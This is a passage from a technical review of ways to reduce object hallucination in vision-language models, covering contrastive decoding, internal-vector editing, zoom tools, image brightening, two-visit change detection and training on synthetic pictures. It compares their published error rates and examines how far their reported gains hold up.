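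| Method | Contrast favours the correct object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% of cases | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% of cases | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% of cases | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% of cases | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's contrast favoured the wrong object more often than not, so strengthening it lowered accuracy further, whereas AvisC's contrast nearly always favoured the correct one. The results also depend on the model. On InstructBLIP-7B, ICD favoured the correct object in only 42.4% of cases and lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%.

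VCD may perform poorly partly because it adds noise to the whole image. *YARD* (2026) argues that the run on the noisy image can still contain real visual evidence, which the subtraction then removes along with the prior. Newer methods try to control the contrast more closely. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026), for example, steers both runs towards the same evidence in the image before combining their predictions.

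### Subtracting a misunderstood question

Removing priors does little to help when a model detects a real watering can but assigns it to the wrong person. Park and colleagues built MVH-Bench to measure such errors and, in March 2026, proposed Reference Shift Contrastive Decoding (RSCD) to reduce them. RSCD's contrast run keeps the image intact and disrupts the model's understanding of the question.

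The first step is to find the layers where the model puts the question together. The researchers showed a model two unrelated photographs and asked it to caption one. They blocked attention between text tokens in a few neighbouring layers at a time. When they blocked it in the middle layers, the model often described the wrong photograph or mixed the two. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the critical layers were 13 to 20. The researchers used 30 pairs of photographs to find them, though the pattern was already clear with three.

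RSCD then makes a second run in which it masks the strongest connections between text tokens in those layers, 70% of them for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 80% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Masking all of them worked much worse, so the contrast run apparently needs to understand part of the question. Finally, RSCD subtracts the scores as VCD does:

z_RSCD(y) = (1 + α) × z(y) − α × z(y | masked question)

Suppose the question is whether the person in the white top is holding a watering can, but the person in the black top has it. In the normal run, "yes" leads "no" by 0.3. In the masked run, the model no longer connects "white top" with "holding", and the presence of any watering can in the image raises the lead to 1.1. With α = 1, the new lead is 0.3 + (0.3 − 1.1), or −0.5, so the model correctly answers no.

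MVH-Bench has five accuracy measures for mix-ups between people or objects and five for mix-ups between views. The table gives the average of all ten as a percentage. Park and colleagues did not report AvisC results for the two newer models.

| Model | No method | VCD | ICD | AvisC | RSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 45.9 | 55.3 |
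| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.4 | 55.1 | 52.0 | – | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 | 58.7 | 57.2 | – | 59.3 |

RSCD raised the average score over the unaided model by 3.7 percentage points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 6.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, it gained only 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for VCD. RSCD's headline gains, up to 25.7 and 94.8 points, sound much larger because they are differences in the sum of the ten percentages, which has a maximum of 1,000. Both figures also compare RSCD with AvisC, which did worse than the unaided model on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

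The rival methods' results also varied widely between runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Over three runs, VCD's sum had a standard deviation of 47.6 points, compared with 2.7 for RSCD, so these results don't establish that VCD made this model worse. AvisC did best in CONCOR but had little effect here. This may be because the wrong answers in CONCOR were objects missing from the picture, while the wrong details in MVH-Bench are visible. A contrast that suppresses answers without visual support would not be expected to suppress a watering can that is in the picture.

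MVH-Bench uses views from different cameras, so this is a test across viewpoints. RSCD also raised the average from 31.7% to 38.1% when LLaVA-OneVision-7B received all the available views, and the share of its captions that matched the requested view from 69% to 77%. But the questions are about actions, attributes, numbers and positions, so they don't test whether a model finds a chair seen from behind. RSCD adds little time because it reuses the model's stored representation of the images. A question took 0.89 seconds with RSCD, 0.81 without any method and 1.38 with VCD.

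### Adding transformed copies

RITUAL, by Woo, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *RITUAL*, adds a second run instead of subtracting one. It randomly flips, rotates, crops or blurs the image, or changes its colours, and combines the probabilities:

p(y | image) + 3 × p(y | transformed image)

If "yes" has a probability of 60% with the original image and 40% with the transformed copy, the weighted average is (60 + 3 × 40) / 4, or 45%, so "no" becomes the more likely answer.

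Woo and colleagues say that the flips, rotations and crops simulate different viewing angles, and that the colour changes and blur account for differences in lighting and sensor noise. The comparison with viewing angles is weak, because flipping or rotating a photograph doesn't reveal or hide parts of an object the way moving the camera can. A crop can make the object more prominent, but it can also cut the object out, which changes the right answer for the cropped copy.

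Colour changes are closer to a real shift, since they resemble a colour cast. But RITUAL changes the picture after the camera has recorded it, so it can't create new shadows or restore detail lost in the dark. Blur is probably the closest match, because a moving or badly focused camera produces something similar.

Some transformations also damage the information needed to answer a question. On a benchmark scored out of 200 per category, changing the colours lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on colour questions from 160 to 143. Flips and rotations lowered its score on position questions from 120 to between 112 and 117. Its score on whether objects were present was 190 without a transformation and at most 195 with one. A variant, RITUAL+, therefore lets the model choose the transformation that seems most useful for the question.

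RITUAL raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 76.2% to 78.8%, but its formula doesn't explain the gain. If a model samples from a weighted average of its probabilities for the original image and a transformed copy, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of its accuracies on the two images. This could beat using the original image alone only if the transformed copies were easier, which seems unlikely. If the program adds the raw scores instead, the weights of 1 and 3 make a typical gap between "yes" and "no" about four times as large. A gap of 0.5 would become 2.0, raising the likelier answer's probability from 62% to 88%, so sampling would come close to greedy decoding.

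Greedy decoding may therefore explain much of the improvement. In *Watch Closely*, LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding alone scored 88.7% on POPE's random questions, 82.7% on the popular ones and 81.1% on the adversarial ones. RITUAL scored 88.9%, 85.8% and 78.8%. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but RITUAL was clearly ahead only on the popular questions.

### Combining parts of the image

The method that *Watch Closely* proposed in December 2025, Hallucination Disentangled Decoding (HDD), both adds and subtracts. A segmentation model first outlines everything in the picture. HDD puts the regions with the largest outlines in one image and the rest of the picture in another, then runs the VLM on the original, the two partial images and a blank one. It keeps the partial image whose answer probabilities differ more from those for the blank image, on the assumption that it contains more useful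 information. The final score is

(1 + α) × [(1 − δ) × z(original) + δ × z(part)] − α × z(blank)

where δ is larger when one part is much more informative than the other. Adding the part is meant to bring out small objects, and subtracting the blank run is meant to remove expectations created by the wording.

A part that differs strongly from a blank image doesn't necessarily contain the right evidence, since it might show a different blue chair. In a very dark photograph, both parts may look almost blank to the model, so δ would be close to zero and HDD would reduce to subtracting a blank run. HDD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions from 81.1% to 83.3%, compared with 81.4% for VCD and 82.7% for SID. However, it needs four inputs to the VLM as well as the segmentation model.

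### Editing what the model stores

*Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids the extra runs. Before a model writes its first word, it processes the image and the question and stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in every layer. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets as the model writes later words, and the value is the information the token contributes to them. Prefill-Time Intervention (PTI) edits these vectors once, and the model then answers normally.

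To decide what to change, the researchers used 100 examples based on COCO photographs to compare the vectors stored when only the object was visible with those stored when only the background was visible. The average difference gives a direction from background towards object. They obtained a similar direction for text by comparing object words with the other words in captions. PTI adds the image direction to all visual tokens and the text direction to the last text token. PTI increased the time per token by at most 2%, whereas VCD roughly doubled it.

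With PTI, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object fell from 47.4% to 15.4% under greedy decoding. Under sampling it fell from 50.2% to 25.8%, while with VCD it was 51.6%. But part of PTI's improvement comes from leaving objects out. In the greedy test, the captions' F1 for objects fell from 75.3 to 72.7. Together with the lower rate of invented objects, this implies that the captions mentioned roughly 59% of the real objects instead of 67%.

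A direction from background towards objects may also have limited use in a cluttered room, because the desks, coats and boxes around the chair are objects too.

### Which error changes

Most of these studies report accuracy and F1 but not the two error rates. The table gives those rates with and without each method, calculated from the published POPE scores. All rows except RSCD's are for adversarial questions about COCO images.

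| Method and model | False affirmations | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| VCD, LLaVA-1.5 | 15% → 22% | 27% → 17% |
| VCD, InstructBLIP | 27% → 20% | 21% → 21% |
| RITUAL, LLaVA-1.5 | 34% → 30% | 13% → 12% |
| HDD, LLaVA-1.5 | 17% → 17% | 21% → 16% |
| HDD, LLaVA-NeXT | 5% → 17% | 28% → 14% |
| PTI, LLaVA-1.5 | 35% → 29% | 14% → 16% |
| PTI, DeepSeek-VL | 13% → 15% | 21% → 17% |
| RSCD, LLaVA-OneVision | 6% → 3% | 19% → 21% |

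The starting rates for LLaVA-1.5 differ widely because the studies used different settings, so only the change within each row is informative. Changes of one or two points may also be due to wrong labels in POPE.

VCD on LLaVA-1.5 and HDD on LLaVA-NeXT made the models much better at confirming objects that were present. Both methods also increased object hallucination in the strict sense, and HDD more than tripled it. RSCD halved false affirmations but slightly increased false denials. PTI made LLaVA-1.5 more cautious and DeepSeek-VL less so. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will shift a new model's errors in the same direction as it did on an earlier model.

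RITUAL reduced both kinds of error on all three models that Woo and colleagues tested. Greedy decoding could do the same, because it avoids the random errors of both kinds that sampling produces.

These POPE results all come from ordinary photographs, with no controlled changes in lighting, viewpoint, prominence or clutter. Running the methods on DarkQA's darkened copies, with greedy decoding as the baseline, would show whether they still help when the image contains little evidence. If VCD works by removing priors, its effect should shrink as the original image becomes as unreadable as the noised one.

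## Mitigation by better visual evidence and training

Changing how a model decodes its answer can't help if the visual tokens contain no trace of the object. Other remedies improve the input by cropping or brightening the image, or by giving the model images of the same place from two visits. Researchers have also changed the models themselves so that they use the images better.

### How a zoom works

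A zoom tool lets a model examine part of an image more closely. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the model gives the corners of a box as coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and the tool returns that crop as a new image. The tool keeps the original and all earlier crops, so the model can return to any of them or zoom further into a crop.

Suppose a model receives a 4,000×3,000-pixel photograph shrunk to a quarter of its width. A mug that was 40 pixels wide is now 10 pixels wide, about a third the width of a Qwen3-VL visual token. The model then uses a tool to crop a 400×300-pixel region containing the mug from the original photograph. If the tool enlarges this region to 1,000×750 pixels, the mug becomes 100 pixels wide and spans about three tokens.

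*AdaGround* (2026), a study of zooming on screenshots, found that crops helped most when the target was narrower than one token and made no significant difference when it was wider than three. Crops can also help by removing distractions. In *Pix2Fact* (2026), which tests questions about small details in large photographs, cropping corrected all 18 failures to find or read the right object, 13 of which involved either low resolution or attention to the wrong thing.

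According to the history in *InSight-doc* (2026), early systems used a separate detector or a fixed script to choose the region to crop, usually in a single round of search. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 made cropping part of the model's own reasoning. Models such as DeepEyes and Mini-o3 then learned through reinforcement learning when and where to zoom.

### When the target could be anywhere

If the mug is too small to recognise in the first view, the model has to guess where to look. Shi and colleagues derived the minimum number of tokens for a search that leaves nothing out:

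tokens ≥ A × S² / m²

Here A is the area of the image in pixels, m is the target's width in pixels and S is the number of tokens the target must span per side to be recognisable. For a 40-pixel mug in an image of 8,000×6,000 pixels, a model that needs one token per side must use at least 30,000 tokens. The minimum falls to about 2,500 with 0.29 tokens per side, which was enough for Gemini 4 on the controlled images. Splitting the search into many small crops doesn't lower the minimum. A search can stop as soon as it finds the mug, but a model can justify answering "no" only after looking closely at every part of the image where the mug could be.

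A badly placed crop therefore leads easily to a false denial. If the crop shows the desk but cuts off the chair beside it, "no chair" may be the right answer for the crop even though there is a chair in the room. Asking the model whether the crop contains the target is not a reliable safeguard. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) tested this on screenshots, where about 10.3% of the crops missed the target. The model flagged 31% of the missing targets but also reported 20% of the visible ones as missing. At those rates, 1,000 crops would produce about 32 correct warnings and 179 false ones.

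Some models make the opposite mistake and answer as if the crop contained the target when it doesn't. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner did this in 85.3% to 100% of cases in which the first crop showed the wrong region. The paper's own model, FaithTWI, zoomed again in 92.4% of such cases. It declared a question unanswerable only after at least one more zoom. This would also be a sensible rule for a robot to follow before reporting that a chair is missing.

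### Finding the object but misreading it

A model can also answer wrongly when the crop contains the target. In AdaGround's tests, this happened in 322 of the 618 errors that remained after cropping. *Look Where It Matters* (2025) reports cases in aerial photographs where its search isolated the right region but the model still misread it, and another where the search missed a small red roof, so the count was too low.

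In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what they see when they zoom in. One photograph shows a woman holding up a smartphone, and there are two edited versions, one with a calculator and one with a TV remote in its place. Without a zoom tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered "smartphone" for all three. DeepEyes, which could zoom, did the same. It enlarged the whole remote and wrote that the closer view confirmed a smartphone. When shown only that crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". DO-Bench's crops reduced false denials, but this example shows that a model can keep an expectation it formed from the full picture even after seeing a good crop.

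The researchers made 762 such sets of three by editing and photographed another 78, swapping the real object between shots. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers correctly for all three versions. If its answers don't depend on the object, it will solve at most 1/27 of the sets (3.7%) on average. The table shows results with every view limited to one million pixels.

| Model | Edited sets solved | Photographed sets solved |
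|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no zoom tool | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, zoom tool | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum thinking, zoom tool | 47.4% | 43.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum thinking, zoom tool | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| ViRA-27B, zoom tool | 68.4% | 75.2% |

ViRA-27B is Qwen3.8-27B after further training on sets of this kind. The training compares several attempts at the same version of a picture and gives each attempt a credit:

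credit = (1 + 0.5 × w) × (c − c̄)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c̄ is the average of the other attempts at that version. The weight w is the product of the model's accuracies on the other versions. A model that always says "smartphone" gets no credit on any version, because its attempts at each version are either all right or all wrong. If only one attempt at the remote is right, that attempt earns a credit of 1, or 1.5 if the model always answers the other two versions correctly.

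The weight seems to improve reading rather than searching. Without it, a smaller model trained the same way zoomed in on the object just as often but misread it more. But the advantage over other training methods is inconsistent. On the photographed sets, a version trained with the same kind of group comparison as ORIC's fine-tuning solved 66.2%, compared with 49.6% for ViRA-9B. That version zoomed two or three times per image, while ViRA-9B usually zoomed once, with a large box.

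Zooming can also make answers worse. On O3-Bench, a general test with large images, the zoom tool lowered the accuracy of ZwZ2-27B from 74.8% to 58.3% when the model already received the images at its maximum resolution. This model had learned to read fine details without a tool.

### Brightening the image first

Park and colleagues tested image brightening as a remedy for false denials in poor light. They ran DarkQA's noisy, dark images through an enhancement model called DarkIR before asking the questions. Accuracy rose significantly at the two darkest levels, where the images had 1/181 and 1/512 of the original light, but fell at the three milder levels, where they had between 1/4 and 1/64.

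Brightening can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so the gains probably come from making faint differences easier for the vision encoder to use. Several models also started near chance, scoring between 30% and 35% at the darkest levels, where random choices would have scored 33.35%. At milder levels, the original image may already contain enough information, so the software can mainly do harm, for example by smoothing away texture or distorting colours.

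This suggests brightening an image only when the model needs it. *CLEAR* (2026) instructs the model to judge whether blur, noise or low resolution hides a detail that the question requires, and to request a restored image only if so. This works only if the model recognizes that something may be hidden, and a model that detects nothing in a dark corner may treat the corner as empty.

Restoring an image could also lead to false affirmations if the software turns noise into something that looks like furniture. The two error rates Park and colleagues published for DarkQA come from a test on unbrightened images, so they don't show whether this happens.

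### Checking the same place on two visits

Xie and colleagues had found that VLMs fail to detect changes in a room mainly because they can't match places between two visits. Their method, STILL (November 2026), leaves the matching to geometry and asks the VLM only about the matched spot. It has three steps:

1. An existing change detector, SceneDiff, proposes objects that may have changed and draws a box around each.
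2. A reconstruction model called π³ builds one 3D model from the frames of both visits. The program projects the object's 3D position into the frames of the other visit and picks the frame that shows this place best. It ignores points that lie more than 5% behind the nearest visible surface, so the box doesn't land on a cupboard standing in front of the spot.
3. A VLM answers two questions. With five frames from each visit, it says whether the object is the same, changed or out of view. With a close-up of the object beside a close-up of the matched place, it says whether the object is still there.

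The final score is

score = √(P_scene × P_place) × c^a

where the two probabilities are those of the answer "changed", c is SceneDiff's own score and a is a constant chosen on separate development scenes. If the close-ups give a probability of 0.9 but the wider view gives only 0.1, the square root is 0.3, so both views must support a change for the score to be high.

If someone has removed the chair, the close-up shows bare floor where it stood, so its absence is visible. The method can locate that spot without detecting the chair, because the walls and the remaining furniture determine where it was.

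The table compares methods on 150 pairs of videos of homes, shops, offices and outdoor scenes, and on 100 pairs filmed in kitchens. The last column gives results for two halves of a single video, with no changes between them.

| Method | F1, everyday scenes | F1, kitchens | Unchanged pairs with a reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained, all frames at once | 9.2 | 3.9 | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, all frames at once | 39.2 | 26.8 | 70% |
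| SceneDiff | 42.9 | 33.5 | 8% |
| STILL with untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 12% |
| STILL | 61.1 | 52.7 | 7% |

The untrained model's false alarms fell from 93% to 12% without any change to its weights, which is strong evidence that it could recognise objects but lacked their locations. Training on the same questions didn't make up for this. Adding STILL's questions about individual objects to the fine-tuned model's training raised its F1 only to 40.5 when it was still given all the frames at once. On the benchmark's main measure, average precision for changed objects, STILL scored 37.8 in everyday scenes, compared with 24.0 for SceneDiff and 5.3 for an older VLM combined with a segmentation model.

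STILL can't report a change that SceneDiff has not proposed, and SceneDiff covers only about three quarters of the changed objects. It found 26% of small objects. Shop shelves can also cause errors, because an identical product may still stand at the matched spot after someone takes one. Very dark frames can make the 3D reconstruction less accurate, so poor light remains a problem for STILL. Its answer also applies to only one location, so a chair moved across the room counts as changed although it is still in the room.

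### The failed attempt to learn the matching

Xie and colleagues also tried to train the VLM to find the matching place itself. Their models were given an object from one visit and predicted a frame and a box in the other visit. A prediction counted as correct if its frame matched π³'s and its box overlapped sufficiently with π³'s.

The models found the places of 32% to 52% of unchanged objects but only 7% to 23% of changed ones. SIFT, a much older method that matches distinctive points between pictures, had nearly the same weakness, finding 53% for unchanged objects and 26% for changed ones. Both rely on the object's appearance, so they have nothing to match when the object has been removed.

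The researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the training videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions on the other half. Reinforcement learning raised the hit rate for changed objects from 27% to 63% on the scenes used for rewards, but on the test scenes the rate went from 14.8% to 14.0%. The model had evidently learned about the particular rooms it was trained on, not how to match places in general. There were only 40 pairs of training videos, so this doesn't show that a VLM could never learn the skill.

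Replacing π³'s locations with learned ones lowered the whole system's average precision in everyday scenes by only 1.3 to 3.5 points, even though most of the learned locations for changed objects were wrong. One reason may be that a removed chair, for example, is also absent from the wrong patch of floor, so the VLM still answers "changed" despite checking the wrong place.

### Training on synthetic pictures

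VLMs may be weak at some visual skills because ordinary training images rarely teach them. Zhou, Yin and colleagues tested this in *VisionFoundry* (April 2026) with a system that makes training examples from just the name of a skill, such as "depth order". GPT-5.2 writes a question, an answer and a description of a picture that makes the answer true. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draws the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checks that it matches the answer. If it still doesn't match after a few corrections, the system discards the example.

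The final dataset has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 for each of ten skills, including spatial relations, colour and viewpoint. The table shows the scores of three models before and after training on it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MiMo-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, both answers in a pair right | 35.3 → 42.0 | 43.3 → 57.3 | 42.7 → 46.7 |
| CV-Bench, 3D questions | 66.0 → 76.5 | 72.3 → 83.7 | 74.4 → 75.3 |
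| RealWorldQA | 65.0 → 66.9 | 65.9 → 67.5 | 63.0 → 64.6 |
| MMBench, general questions | 75.8 → 76.1 | 50.5 → 81.6 | 66.6 → 73.8 |
| MMMU, university-level questions | 48.0 → 47.1 | 49.4 → 52.3 | 40.1 → 40.7 |
| OCRBench, reading text | 82.7 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 82.9 | 75.4 → 75.2 |

All three models improved on the perception tests in the first three rows, and the losses elsewhere were small. But MiMo-VL's 31-point gain on MMBench is too large to be explained by better perception alone. Training on 10,000 short answers probably also taught it to reply in the format the scoring program accepts, which could have inflated its perception scores too. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are more convincing, because its MMBench score hardly changed while its score on 3D questions rose by 10.5 points.

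None of these tests measures whether a model can tell that a particular object is present under different conditions. The dataset includes training questions about viewpoint, but it does not pair images of the same object from different sides.

### Keeping the object fixed while the view changes

A more direct approach is to show a model the same object under different conditions and train it to give the same answer each time. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) does this with rendered scenes. It pairs each question whose answer doesn't depend on the camera, such as which kinds of object a scene contains, with images from four viewpoints. This made the training set about 3.5 times as large. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B reached a mean F1 of 0.924, up 0.20. On one of the tests, however, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.37, and only 39 of 100 outputs contained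 a readable object.

This kind of training risks teaching the model to report objects that it can't see. If a cupboard hides the chair from one of the four cameras, the required answer still lists the chair.

*Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) trains its model, EPOS-VLM, to give an object one description in every frame that shows it. A separate VLM first writes the description from crops that together cover as much of the object's surface as possible. This could help a robot recognise a blue chair from behind, but it could also lead the model to mention a label on the front of an object when the current view doesn't show it.

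*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) rewards a model for giving consistent answers to transformed copies of an image. The method first removes questions with words such as "left" or "clockwise", because rotating or flipping the image may change their answers. This leaves about 7,000 of 8,082 examples. As with RITUAL, these transformations are a poor substitute for moving the camera.

Lighting has received less attention. STILL's training data may address it most directly, since its videos record the same rooms at different times, and the correct answer for an object that stayed in place is "same" even when the light and angle have changed. But light and viewpoint change together in these videos, so the results can't show how much the model learned about lighting.

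### Aligning the model's internal vectors

In *From Suppression to Repair* (October 2026), Zhao, Dong and colleagues present ResOT, a method that adjusts the model's internal vectors while it answers, without changing its weights. They start with 5,000 COCO images, each with a faithful caption and one in which GPT-3.5 has inserted hallucinations. They run the model on both captions and record its vectors in the upper half of the layers.

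The two groups of vectors overlap, and removing every feature linked to hallucination would also remove useful information. ResOT therefore looks for the main directions in which the hallucinated group varies and subtracts whatever they share with the main directions of the faithful group. Within the few directions that remain, it shifts and rescales the hallucinated group to match the faithful one. In one dimension, the rule is

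new value = μ_F + (σ_F / σ_H) × (z − μ_H)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the faithful (F) and hallucinated (H) groups. If the hallucinated values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the faithful ones a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 6 should move to 2. ResOT moves it only part of the way, and further if the value looks more typical of the hallucinated group. A 70% correction would give 3.2.

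Zhao and colleagues tested ResOT on three older models with 7-billion-parameter language models. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.4% to 29.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 56.8% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 46.2% to 39.8% for InstructBLIP. On a separate benchmark, AMBER, the captions mentioned nearly the same share of real objects as before, with changes of at most 1.4 percentage points. However, GPT-4o rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions as slightly less detailed, and two of the models lost about 0.2 points on a test of reading text in images.

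### Cost, errors and transfer

Zooming adds the most computation at answer time. For each set of three pictures at one million pixels, the zoom tool raised Qwen3.8-27B's use from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, and ViRA-27B used 60,000. STILL takes about 28 seconds for a pair of visits, 25 of which are spent on SceneDiff. ResOT makes LLaVA-1.5 about 19% slower. Training on VisionFoundry's data adds no computation at answer time, but it requires generating the pictures and retraining the model.

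How mitigation affects the two types of error depends more on the specific method than on which of the two families it belongs to. Better evidence reduces false denials if the crop or the matched place is right. At its measured precision and recall, SceneDiff makes about 113 false reports for every 100 real changes, and many of these amount to denying that an object is still in its place. STILL finds slightly more of the changes and makes only about 37 false reports. PeKit's similarity threshold and IPLoc-ID's final yes-or-no answer can reject a candidate, but zooming has no such built-in check.

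Among methods that change the model, ORIC's fine-tuning mainly reduced false claims that an object was present. ResOT's effect depended on the model. The rates below are estimates from ResOT's published POPE averages.

| Model | False affirmations | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19% → 16% | 13% → 11% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 36% → 19% | 7% → 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 18% → 13% | 14% → 15% |

mPLUG-Owl2 showed the largest gain in accuracy, from 78.2% to 82.5%, but it also missed more than twice as many of the objects that were present. For a robot looking for a chair, that could be a bad exchange.

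STILL offers the clearest test of transfer, because its training included no kitchens. Training the VLM raised F1 by 15.9 points in everyday scenes but by only 5.8 in kitchens, so much of the benefit did not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of scene. The benefit of supplying the right place did not shrink in the same way, since the untrained VLM did slightly better in kitchens than elsewhere. After training on edited photographs, ViRA-27B also kept its lead over its untrained version on real ones, but those were all indoor scenes from one camera, and every question described where the object was. The evidence for ResOT is narrower still, because its calibration images and the photographs in its main hallucination tests both come from COCO.
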